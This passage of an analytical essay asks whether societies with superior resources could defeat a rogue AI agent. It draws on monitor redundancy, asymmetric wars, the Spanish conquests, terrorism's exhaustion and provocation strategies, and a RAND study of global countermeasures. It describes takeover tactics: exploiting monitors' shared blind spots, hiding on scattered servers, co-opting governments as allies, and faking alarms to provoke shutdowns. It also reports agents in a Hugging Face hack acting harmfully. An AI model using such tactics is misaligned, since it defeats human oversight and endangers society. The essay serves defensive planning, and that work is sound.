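The covariance measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Suppose a tenth of tasks are hard, and that *b* and *t* are both 55% on hard tasks and 5% on the rest. Each averages 10%, so if failures were independent, a flaw would get through on 1% of tasks. The actual figure is 3.25%, because the writer and the checker both fail most often on the hard tasks. Ghanem suggests testing whether a checker misses more of the writer's flaws than of flaws from elsewhere. He expects conventional testing tools and mathematical proofs to provide checks that are more independent for the kinds of flaw they cover.

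If five AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a blind spot they all share, the beta-factor formula raises that to one in 20. A rogue agent running a copy of the monitors' model could search for that blind spot in private.

Shared models could also fail by turning against the defenders. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which hundreds of agents took part in unauthorized, harmful activity and few refused. A defense with 900 services split evenly among three base models could lose 300 services at once if one of those models failed this way.

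The most capable models seem to be the most alike, so a defender with limited resources must choose between skill and independence. Superior resources allow a defender to have both, by running the best model for most of the work and using older models, conventional software and people to check it. These checks raise *q*, the amount of defending compute needed to match a unit of the agent's, but a defender with a large enough lead can supply the extra compute.

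### When extra protection backfires

Adding backups can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger.

Extra parts make a system more complicated and can create new ways for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor gives Sagan's example of an aircraft with two additional engines. The plane is less likely to lose all its engines, but more likely to have one explode and bring it down. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for terrorists.

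People may also do less when they think others are checking. Sagan calls this shirking, and the design expert Don Norman illustrates it in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Sagan also worries that people who feel protected take bigger risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. A government that trusted its AI monitors might likewise put more powerful AI systems in charge of its power grid than it would without the monitors.

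In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replies that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards together are 84% effective, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, two guards are 92% effective and six are over 99% effective. Bunn found no public data that could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* supports Sagan on shared failures and shirking, but not on risk-taking by itself.

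Bunn also points out that one traitor matters less in a larger force. If three attackers face five guards and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. This is a good argument for resource superiority as long as guards change sides one at a time, but copies of an AI model might all change sides together.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that operators don't expect, and tight coupling lets a fault spread before anyone has time to understand it. His argument gives a more general reason to distrust backups, because they add parts and can make the system harder to understand.

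Power grids show how tight coupling works. Suppose ten identical lines each carry 85% of their capacity. If one fails, the other nine each carry 94% and the grid survives. If two fail, the other eight each carry 106%, so they overload and shut down too. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working, so the company did not notice that its lines were failing. The failures spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

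Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes between failures that spread from part to part and failures with a common outside cause. The two need different remedies. Running each of the grid's ten lines at 75% of capacity would let it survive the loss of two, but would not help if an attacker could switch off all ten. Using different control software on different lines would help against that attacker, but not against an overload. *Beyond Normal Accidents* ranks redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and recommends removing hazards and simplifying the system where possible.

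### What held in Ukraine

Ukraine's power grid has survived an enemy looking for ways to bring it down. Russia began large-scale strikes on the grid in October 2022. On November 23, missiles disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control from the grid and left most of the country without power, but engineers reconnected the plants within days. In the spring of 2024, strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand.

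Ukraine's grid kept working partly because the country had nuclear, hydroelectric and coal-fired plants and could import electricity, having connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022. Repair crews also helped by working quickly, and they had replacement equipment, much of it donated. Even so, many people had electricity for only part of the day.

Communications survived in a similar way. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, and cut off about 24 million customers. Many bought SIM cards from its two main rivals, and Kyivstar restored service in about a week. The army relied heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which made its communications harder to destroy but added a new shared cause of failure. In July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's software shut Starlink down around the world for about two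 and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

Ukraine's success is only partial evidence about defending against a rogue agent, because much of the electricity, equipment and money came from countries that Russia was not bombing. If an agent attacked every country at once, no country would have an undamaged neighbor to help it.

### What has to survive

The Survival premise can mean that normal life continues, that governments keep functioning, or that the human species does not die out, and each of these has different backups.

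| What survives | Main backups | What could defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| Normal life | Competing banks, suppliers and power stations | A flaw in software they share, or the loss of many large transformers |
| Governments | Deputies, regional authorities and copies of records abroad | Loss of communications, or AI advisers that all fail together |
| The species | Eight billion people spread over every continent and many islands | Several engineered diseases at once, or worldwide loss of harvests |

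Normal life is easy to interrupt. People can pay in cash when card networks fail, but nobody can quickly replace hundreds of large transformers, because manufacturers often take more than a year to deliver one. Defenders' compute has a similar weak point, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Governments can protect their records fairly cheaply by keeping copies abroad. Shortly before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let ministries store data abroad, and it kept its records when missiles hit buildings at home. But a government also needs officials who can reach one another and citizens who believe its orders are genuine, and backing up records doesn't provide these.

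Humanity has more redundancy than anything it has built. Most disasters that would end normal life would leave many survivors, and even one that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million, within the range of estimates for the world's population when farming began. Yet people have no substitute for breathable air, fresh water or food, and they share much the same biology. An engineered disease could exploit that shared biology as a computer virus exploits a widely used program, although isolated groups might escape infection.

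Unlike survivors of a natural disaster, survivors of a rogue agent's attack might have to rebuild while still facing the agent, which could have its own backups, such as copies of itself on scattered servers. Eight million people without power stations or data centers would no longer have resource superiority. The agent would have it instead if it still had a few working data centers and enough robots to maintain them.

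## What wars won by the weaker side show

A society that survives an agent's attacks still has to keep fighting until the agent is gone, and the Endurance premise assumes it will. History gives some reason to doubt this, because rich countries have often abandoned wars against much weaker opponents while they still had plenty of money and soldiers.

### How often the stronger side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied 197 wars between very unequal opponents since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A war qualified if the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's power. For example, a war would qualify if one country had 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy.

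Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* covers 200 wars up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell steadily over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as losses for the stronger side, so the last figure does not mean that weak sides won half of the recent wars. The number of recent wars is also small. If five of them had ended differently, the figure would have moved by about 12 percentage points.

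Some of the winners were weak only by this measure of power. China counts as the stronger side in the Second Opium War of 1856–60 because it had far more people. It lost to Britain and France, whose better ships and guns the measure leaves out.

The measure also groups together very different gaps. The United States had about 50 times North Vietnam's power. If compute could stand in for power, a newly escaped agent might face a gap of 100,000 to one.

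### Why strong sides lose

The oldest of the main explanations is that the two sides have unequal stakes. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that rebels in a colony could not invade the country that ruled them. That country could always raise another army, so the rebels could win only by making it politically impossible to send one. The war was total for the rebels but only one of many priorities for their opponent. In 1954 the Vietnamese defeated a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu that made up only 3% of French forces in Indochina, and France gave up the war.

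Arreguín-Toft objects that unequal stakes cannot explain why strong sides lose more often now than in the nineteenth century, since the gap in power is similar. He thinks it matters more whether both sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. If both sides use the same kind, the stronger side can use its greater power effectively. If they use opposite kinds, the weaker side can avoid a decisive fight and prolong the war until its opponent's public loses patience.

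His figures partly support this. Strong sides won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63% of those in which the two sides used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. But his data included only 22 such wars, 14 of them won by the weaker side. His table also puts France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan in the same-approach group, so three of the best-known guerrilla victories are exceptions to his theory.

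The theory explains little of the long decline in strong sides' success rate either. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from 6% of the total before 1850 to 22% after 1950. If strong sides had won 37% of those wars and 76% of the rest throughout, their overall success rate would have fallen from 74% to 67%. It actually fell from 88% to 49%.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, attribute the decline to motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched through villages and got much of their food there, so they learned who lived in a district and who was fighting. A modern army depends on fuel and spare parts from its own bases, and its soldiers have less contact with the people who could identify the guerrillas. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanization and civilian deaths from 1989 to 2016, although an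 army that cannot tell guerrillas from farmers might be expected to kill more civilians. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, which draws on American and British units in Iraq, argues that how commanders use their forces matters as well as the number of vehicles.

Guerrillas' weapons have also improved. In *Weapons of the Weak*, Pischedda, Gilli and Gilli (2025) argue that earlier research neglected this improvement, and they link guerrilla firepower to the outcomes of campaigns from 1800 to 2005.

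The political scientist Patricia Sullivan compares wars by what the stronger side is trying to achieve. An army can seize territory or remove a government by force alone, but it needs people's cooperation to make a new government last. Major powers' interventions lasted 15 months on average when force alone could achieve their aims, and 75% succeeded, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's page *Patricia L. Sullivan*. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded. Live Science's *Study: Brute Force Won't Win Iraq War* reports that her model gave the American invasion of Iraq an almost 70% chance of removing Saddam Hussein's government, but just under a 26% chance of keeping a new one in power without popular support.

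Other researchers emphasize outside support and sanctuary (a place where fighters can rest and rearm out of the enemy's reach). *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study of 89 insurgencies by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, found that insurgents did much better with a sanctuary and usually weakened when a foreign sponsor withdrew its help. Support is probably not the whole explanation, since Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides with no outside help were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched.

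### The American war in Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against North Vietnam and the Vietcong guerrillas in the South. At the peak it had about 500,000 soldiers there, roughly a quarter of 1% of the US population. It withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

| Explanation | The stronger side should lose when | Fit with Vietnam |
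|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | Only the weaker side is fighting for survival | Good |
| Opposed strategies | One side attacks forces and the other attacks will | Mixed |
| Mechanized armies | Its soldiers learn little from local people | Good for the guerrilla war, poor for the final conquest |
| War aims | It needs the cooperation of people it cannot control | Good |
| Outside support and sanctuary | Its enemy has supplies and refuges it cannot reach | Good |

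Mack's theory explains why the United States withdrew from Vietnam even though it was winning most of its battles. North Vietnam and the Vietcong suffered heavy losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968, but the attack shocked the American public, and Washington refused its generals' request for another 200,000 soldiers. But low stakes do not explain every limit on the American effort. Arreguín-Toft says American leaders came to see the war as a test of their country's credibility, and held back partly because they feared China would enter the war.

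He divides the war into four contests that took place at roughly the same time. The United States failed to break North Vietnam's will by bombing, and its large sweeps through the countryside failed against guerrillas. It won the battles between regular units. Its Phoenix program, which he classes as an attack on civilians, also did well, killing many Vietcong leaders. All four results fit his theory, but the war as a whole is hard to classify. In the text of his article he says the two sides used opposite approaches, but in the table at the end he lists them as using the same one.

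The Marines had some success by placing small groups of their men in villages to work with local fighters, which fits Lyall and Wilson's argument. The work was slow, and it could not have stopped the regular North Vietnamese army that captured Saigon with tanks in 1975.

Sullivan's distinction fits the American aims well. The United States wanted the government in Hanoi to stop supporting the war, and it wanted the South Vietnamese to support their own government. It was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi. North Vietnam also had weapons from China and the Soviet Union, and supply routes and refuges in Laos and Cambodia. Because so many explanations fit, we can't tell from Vietnam which is right. The explanations differ more in what they imply about a fight with a rogue AI agent.

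### Fighting an enemy at home

Defenders against an agent trying to rule the world would have nowhere to withdraw to. By Mack's reasoning, they would behave more like Britain in the Second World War, when the main parties formed a coalition and suspended elections, than like the United States in Vietnam.

However, defenders would need to believe that their survival was at stake. Mack stresses that political support depends on what people think is at stake, whether or not they are right. An agent that stole a little money and computing time would look like an ordinary criminal, and a campaign against it would have to compete with schools and hospitals for funds. Defenders might therefore make only a limited effort in the early years, when the agent would be easiest to destroy.

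The agent would also lack popular support. Guerrillas depend on people who feed them, warn them and replace their dead. They get much of this help because a foreign army unites groups that would otherwise quarrel. Against a rogue agent, that unity would favor the defenders, because the agent would be the outsider and people would not join it to free their country from foreign rule.

An agent can replace its losses by copying itself, so it would need fewer supporters than guerrillas do. It could hire technicians who thought they were working for an ordinary company, or offer its services to a government that wanted an advantage over a rival. One employee who controlled a data center might help it more than a large number of sympathizers. Its helpers might still report it once they understood what it was.

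AI safety researchers disagree about whether defenders could eliminate small groups of agents scattered across many computers. Those computers could hide agents as forests hide guerrillas. In the nineteenth century, Russia spent almost 30 years trying to conquer the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus Mountains who raided its columns and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians finally cut down thousands of trees to bring up heavy artillery. Defenders could remove an agent's cover by shutting down the cloud services it used, but they depend on those services too.

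Defenders would have better sources of information than an army fighting in a foreign country. Cloud companies keep records of their customers, and most owners of hacked servers would want the agent removed. Destroying the agent would also be what Sullivan calls a brute-force aim, because it would not require the agent's agreement. But it would require cooperation from the people and governments that controlled the agent's computers. A single state could give the agent a refuge, as Laos and Cambodia did for North Vietnam's forces.

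Patience helps guerrillas because the other side's public tires of the war. An agent does not get tired or old, and it might stay quiet for years. But waiting could hurt an agent more than it hurts guerrillas, because its chips wear out and its opponents keep getting more of them. If the world's compute tripled every year, an agent that stopped growing for five years would be left with 1/243 of its original share. It would gain by waiting only if better algorithms, new allies or the defenders' neglect made up for that loss.

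### Three meanings of winning

Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark about Vietnam: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The remark applies to guerrillas whose enemy will eventually leave. An AI agent that merely avoids destruction has not taken over anything, so writers who use guerrilla victories as evidence about AI need to say whether they mean survival or takeover.

| What the weaker side achieves | Example | Equivalent for a rogue agent |
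|---|---|---|
| It outlasts an occupier | Algerian rebels against France, 1954–62 | Defenders stop trying to remove it from some networks or territory |
| It survives undefeated | Karen rebels in Myanmar, since 1949 | It keeps running on scattered computers |
| It conquers the stronger side | Cuban rebels, 1959 | It takes control of the civilization opposing it |

Most of the famous guerrilla victories belong in the first row. France lost Algeria but kept its own government, army and territory, and the Algerian rebels did not seek to rule France. Rogue agents that survived as the Karen rebels have would be a lasting source of crime and would become more dangerous if conditions changed in their favor.

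The weaker side conquered the stronger in very few of the wars on Arreguín-Toft's list. Fidel Castro's rebels took over the whole Cuban state, but they had wide support among Cubans, and the army they were fighting fell apart. Weaker countries sometimes won territory from stronger ones, as Japan won Taiwan from China in 1895. No weaker side on the list invaded a much stronger country and then ruled all of it.

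The Manchus, who were greatly outnumbered by the Chinese, captured Beijing in 1644 and went on to rule all of China. Many Chinese soldiers and officials changed sides and helped them, and rebels had already overthrown the ruling dynasty before the Manchus arrived.

### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that greater resources bring security. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby.

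Steel swords, armor, horses and some guns gave the Spaniards a large advantage in battle, and Cortés built ships on the lake around Tenochtitlan to cut off the city's supplies. But the Spaniards already had most of these weapons in 1520, when the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and held off the Spaniards for more than two centuries.

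Disease weakened both the Aztec and Inca empires. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs had expelled Cortés, and it killed their new emperor and much of the population before Cortés returned. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor in the 1520s. Two of his sons then fought over the succession in a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived.

Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of local allies from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. Arreguín-Toft treats a coalition as a single side, and by that rule the army that took the city was not obviously the weaker one, though the Spaniards were a small part of it and ended up ruling their allies.

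An agent could try the same thing by helping one country against another and making itself harder to remove with each success. The governments it helped might believe, as the Tlaxcalans probably did, that they were the ones using a powerful newcomer. The defenders' advantage in resources would then shrink without the agent having to defeat anyone by itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared AI with the conquistadors in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and other ports for Portugal in the early sixteenth century. Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, he had no new disease to help him, so his victories are better evidence that a small force with somewhat better technology and planning can win. Afonso's victories are weaker evidence about total conquest, because Portugal gained ports and control over trade while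 the large Asian empires inland survived.

The conquistadors had some advantages that a rogue agent might lack. Spain sent them reinforcements, and neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could attack Spain. An agent would have no homeland beyond its enemies' reach. The Aztecs also had no horses or steel of their own, whereas people defending against an agent would have AI. If that AI were much less capable than the agent, or helped the agent, the comparison with Mexico and Peru would be closer.

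### Wars that never happened

The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions are easier to forget. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived.

The figures for modern wars have a similar problem. Weak groups that expect to lose often give in or never rebel, so weak sides with good prospects are overrepresented in the wars that take place. Suppose there are 100 possible challengers, 80 with a 5% chance of winning and 20 with a 40% chance. If all 100 fought, about 12 would win. If all 20 of the stronger challengers fought but only eight of the weaker ones did, there would be about 8.4 victories in 28 wars. The recorded success rate would be 30%, although a challenger picked at random from the 100 would have only a 12% chance.

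Arreguín-Toft counts only conflicts with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so he also misses many revolts that governments crushed before they became wars. The record is biased the other way too, because it omits cases where the stronger side conceded without a fight, as Britain did in many of its colonies.

He also leaves out wars in which the balance of forces changed dramatically, an omission that matters a great deal because a rogue agent might grow. His list includes the Chinese Communists' defeat in 1930–35 but not their victory in 1949, by which time they had built a large conventional army. Their history is a better warning about a rogue agent than most of the guerrilla wars on the list, because they survived while weak and defeated their opponent after becoming strong.

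An agent might also choose its fights differently from a human rebel. A success rate of about 30% would overstate the chances of a cornered agent with nothing to lose, and might understate those of a well-hidden one that waited until it had grown.

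## Exhausting a rich defender or provoking it to harm itself

Defenders fighting a rogue agent at home cannot withdraw as France did from Algeria, but they can still spend too much or damage themselves. An attacker using an exhaustion strategy tries to win by making continued defense a greater burden than the opponent will bear. A provocation is an attack meant to draw a response that harms the responder more than the attack did.

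An agent could try to exhaust a rich defender with many small attacks. Suppose it breaks into 1,000 small companies every day, and each spends $10,000 cleaning up. The companies are right to pay, but together they lose $3.65 billion a year for as long as the attacks continue. The agent could instead try to provoke the defender into harming itself. If it breaks into one bank and plants evidence that it controls all the others, the government might close every bank for a week. This takes only one attack, but it fails if the government keeps the banks open.

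*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) describes how human groups have used both exhaustion and provocation. Kydd and Walter argue that terrorists are too weak to get what they want by force, so they use violence to change what other people believe. In a campaign of exhaustion, which the paper calls attrition, terrorists try to convince a government that its policy will keep getting people killed. This works best when the government cares little about the issue, cannot easily retaliate and has a low tolerance for losses. Kydd and Walter say attrition helped persuade Britain to leave Cyprus, Palestine and Aden.

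Terrorists who use provocation goad a government into harming the people they claim to represent, so that moderates turn against the government. For years Spain answered attacks by the Basque group ETA with repression of the Basque community, and many Basques turned against the government even if they disapproved of ETA. Such a reaction can bring a group recruits and shelter. According to *Do the Means Match the Ends*, attrition improves a group's bargaining position, while provocation improves its military position.

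Kydd and Walter think provocation works only on governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government that refuses to punish people indiscriminately cannot be provoked, while one willing to commit genocide may wipe out the terrorists' supporters. Democracies may be especially easy to provoke, because voters want to see their leaders act and quiet work, such as infiltrating a terrorist cell, is hidden from them.

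### Al-Qaeda's million-to-one claim

Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, claimed to be using both strategies in a video from October 2004. According to ABC News' *Full Transcript of Bin Laden Video* (2004), he spoke of "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy", as he believed Muslim fighters had bled the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. He also said that it was "easy for us to provoke and bait this administration", and that American generals would race to any remote place where two fighters raised an al-Qaeda banner.

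Osama bin Laden repeated an estimate that al-Qaeda had spent $500,000 on the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the United States had lost at least $500 billion in the attacks and their aftermath. He correctly calculated that this was a million dollars lost for each dollar spent. But he overstated the American budget deficit, putting it at more than $1 trillion. CBS News reported an expected deficit of $377 billion for 2003, and the fight against terrorism was only one of its causes.

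Bin Laden's $500 billion figure combines the damage from the attacks with what the United States later chose to spend. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart separate these costs in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011).

| Cost to the United States | In 2009 | 2001–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the September 11 attacks | None | About $200 billion |
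| Extra spending on security at home | $85 billion | $690 billion |
| Indirect costs of security, such as airport delays | $47 billion | $417 billion |
| Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | $150 billion | Not estimated |

The damage alone was about 400,000 times what al-Qaeda said it had spent. Even without the wars, the response cost more than five times as much as the damage. The costs in the 2009 column total $282 billion, or about 2% of American economic output that year. A rich country can waste that much for a long time without going bankrupt.

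The wars are harder to blame on al-Qaeda. The Taliban government in Afghanistan was sheltering the group, so the war there had a direct defensive purpose. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, and Kydd and Walter note that the Bush administration had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before them. Al-Qaeda may have made the invasion of Iraq politically possible, but it did not force the United States to invade.

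Bin Laden's ratio also leaves out how often he could repeat the attack. At a million to one, $12 million spent on attacks would have cost the United States about a year's output. Al-Qaeda could probably have raised that much, but it never managed a second attack on that scale because it lacked trained people and opportunities. A rogue agent that can copy itself would have less trouble finding skilled labor, so defenders would have to rely more on limiting its opportunities.

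### How many attacks would justify the spending

Mueller and Stewart also asked whether the extra security was worth its price. They calculated its yearly benefit as:

number of successful attacks expected without it × loss from each attack × reduction in risk

They compared this with $75 billion of extra government spending in 2009. They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. The table shows how many attacks the country would have had to expect for the spending to break even.

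| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A successful version of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | Nearly one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in New York | One every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the increase was wasteful. Their conclusion depends on how likely the largest attacks are, since a 1-in-30 yearly chance of nuclear terrorism could justify the whole budget. They replied that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism.

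A rogue agent might do even more harm than a nuclear bomb. If an attack cost $100 trillion, slightly less than the world's annual output, the same $75 billion program would break even at one such attack every 600 years. Their result is therefore a poor argument against preparing for rogue agents, but their method would help governments avoid paying for defenses that hardly reduce the risk.

Officials often skipped this kind of calculation after 2001. The Department of Homeland Security frequently gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could therefore get 80 points, while one that was certain to be attacked but had half the score for vulnerability and consequences got 60.

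The response also killed people. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays led some travelers to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

### Whether the strategy worked

The United States did not go bankrupt, and its response drove the Taliban from power. American troops left Saudi Arabia within two years of the attacks, as al-Qaeda had demanded, but by then the United States had invaded Iraq.

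Other groups have done little better. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compared the stated aims of 28 groups on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations with what they achieved. The groups achieved three of their 42 aims, or 7%. Also counting four limited successes, including al-Qaeda's effort to expel the United States from the Persian Gulf, raises the figure to 17%.

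Hezbollah won two of the three victories by driving foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon. The Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka, though the army destroyed them in 2009. Both groups mainly attacked military targets. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their aims. Abrahms thinks attacks on civilians convince people that the attackers want to destroy their society, which makes them refuse to make concessions.

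Abrahms's measure counts only changes in policy, not publicity, new recruits or damage to the enemy. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, terrorism mostly fails to produce political change but often succeeds as communication. His list also excludes groups that won and stopped fighting before 2001, such as those that Kydd and Walter credit with driving Britain out of its colonies. But he gives terrorism full credit for every success, even where a peace process may have helped.

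Kydd and Walter are more impressed by terrorism's record, citing Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms objects that Pape counted minor gains, such as Israel's release of one Hamas leader from prison, and that ten of the eleven campaigns he studied targeted the same three countries.

The low success rate Abrahms found is only partly reassuring to a defender facing a rogue agent, because he measured what attackers gained and not what defenders lost. Al-Qaeda needed governments to change their policies, but an agent might benefit just from having weaker opponents. If defenders reacted to an attack by shutting down much of their own compute, the agent's share of the world's resources would grow, as it would in an epidemic that hurt people but not machines.

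### Three extreme responses to a rogue agent

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered how much harm such a response might do. He examined three ways the United States might act quickly and alone against an agent that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the Internet, and specialized AI that would fight the agent.

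A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Planners would also have to leave time between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

Even then, many of the agent's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength, and large data centers may be well shielded. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more of the pulse, so the attack could cripple people's electricity supply. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it.

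Vermeer also found no reliable way to turn off the Internet.

| Method | Why it might work | Why the agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest network providers withdraw the routes they advertise | Most of the Internet would become unreachable | Many providers are outside the United States, and an agent might set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have headquarters in the United States | Other computers keep copies of the records for about a day, and software can use the numbers directly |
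| Disconnect the busiest exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling 10 to 20 exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as private networks and satellites |

The redundancy that helps society survive an attack would also help the agent survive a partial Internet shutdown. The shutdown could stop payments and disrupt public safety systems while leaving the agent a slower way to communicate. It would only contain the agent, so defenders would still have to find and remove it, without using the Internet to coordinate. This resembles the middling brutality that makes provocation succeed, because it would do great harm to society without destroying the attacker. An agent that had prepared for a shutdown might try to cause one.

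Vermeer thinks specialized AI is relatively more likely to work, though it remains speculative. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the agent wanted. Another would hunt for the agent and delete it. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centers to run on, while the agent would have to steal computing time. This is a good use of superior resources, but the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it might go rogue too.

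The study is preliminary, and Vermeer deliberately left out local measures. He thinks cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if defenders knew where the agent was. His findings are a strong reason not to rely on a last-minute global shutdown, but they do not show that defenders would be helpless.

### Responding to alarms that may be false

An agent could provoke a shutdown without carrying out a real attack. Suppose a shutdown costs 100 units and stops an attack completely, while ignoring a real attack costs 10,000. If the chance that an alarm is real is *p*, ignoring it costs *p* × 10,000 on average. Shutting down is cheaper when

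*p* > 100/10,000 = 1%

If a shutdown would stop only one attack in five, which seems possible given Vermeer's findings, the chance of a real attack would have to exceed 5% to justify shutting down.

The 1% rule is sensible for a single alarm, but an agent that can fake alarms can exploit it. Suppose there are two real attacks in a year. With no fakes, defenders shut down twice and lose 200 units. If the agent adds 98 equally convincing fakes, 2% of the alarms are real, so defenders following the rule shut down 100 times and lose 10,000 units. If the agent spends a hundredth of a unit on each fake, it causes 9,800 units of additional losses by spending about one unit.

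With 298 fakes, only 0.67% of the alarms are real. Under the rule, defenders now ignore every alarm, so both real attacks succeed. The agent can use fakes to wear defenders out or to hide an attack, much as false bug reports can make a real one hard to find.

Faking an attack is less useful if defenders can take a cheaper step before shutting down. Suppose they can isolate a few suspect data centers and inspect them for 5 units, and the inspection exposes nine fakes in ten and never dismisses a real attack. If defenders shut down only when the inspection finds no sign of a fake, each fake costs them 15 units on average instead of 100.

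| Fake alarms, besides two real attacks | Shut down every time | Ignore every alarm | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20,000 | 210 |
| 98 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,680 |
| 298 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4,680 |

The agent would now need to send about 1,300 fakes, rather than 198, before defenders lost less by ignoring every alarm. But inspection takes time. If each real attack did 1,000 units of damage while defenders were checking, inspecting first would add 2,000 units to their losses in every row. It would then be worthwhile only if the agent sent at least 24 fakes. Against a very fast attack, defenders may have to isolate many systems at once and investigate afterward, so they need isolation methods that are easy to reverse.

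### Making defenders harder to provoke

Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis could let governments respond quickly and locally, so that none has to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

Spending limits would also help. In the false-alarm example, an alarm with a 0.5% chance of being real justifies spending at most 50 units. A fixed limit would be dangerous, because an agent that knew the limit could design an attack that cost more than that to stop. The limit should rise as the evidence gets stronger, and emergency programs should expire unless officials can show that the programs still reduce the risk enough to justify their cost.

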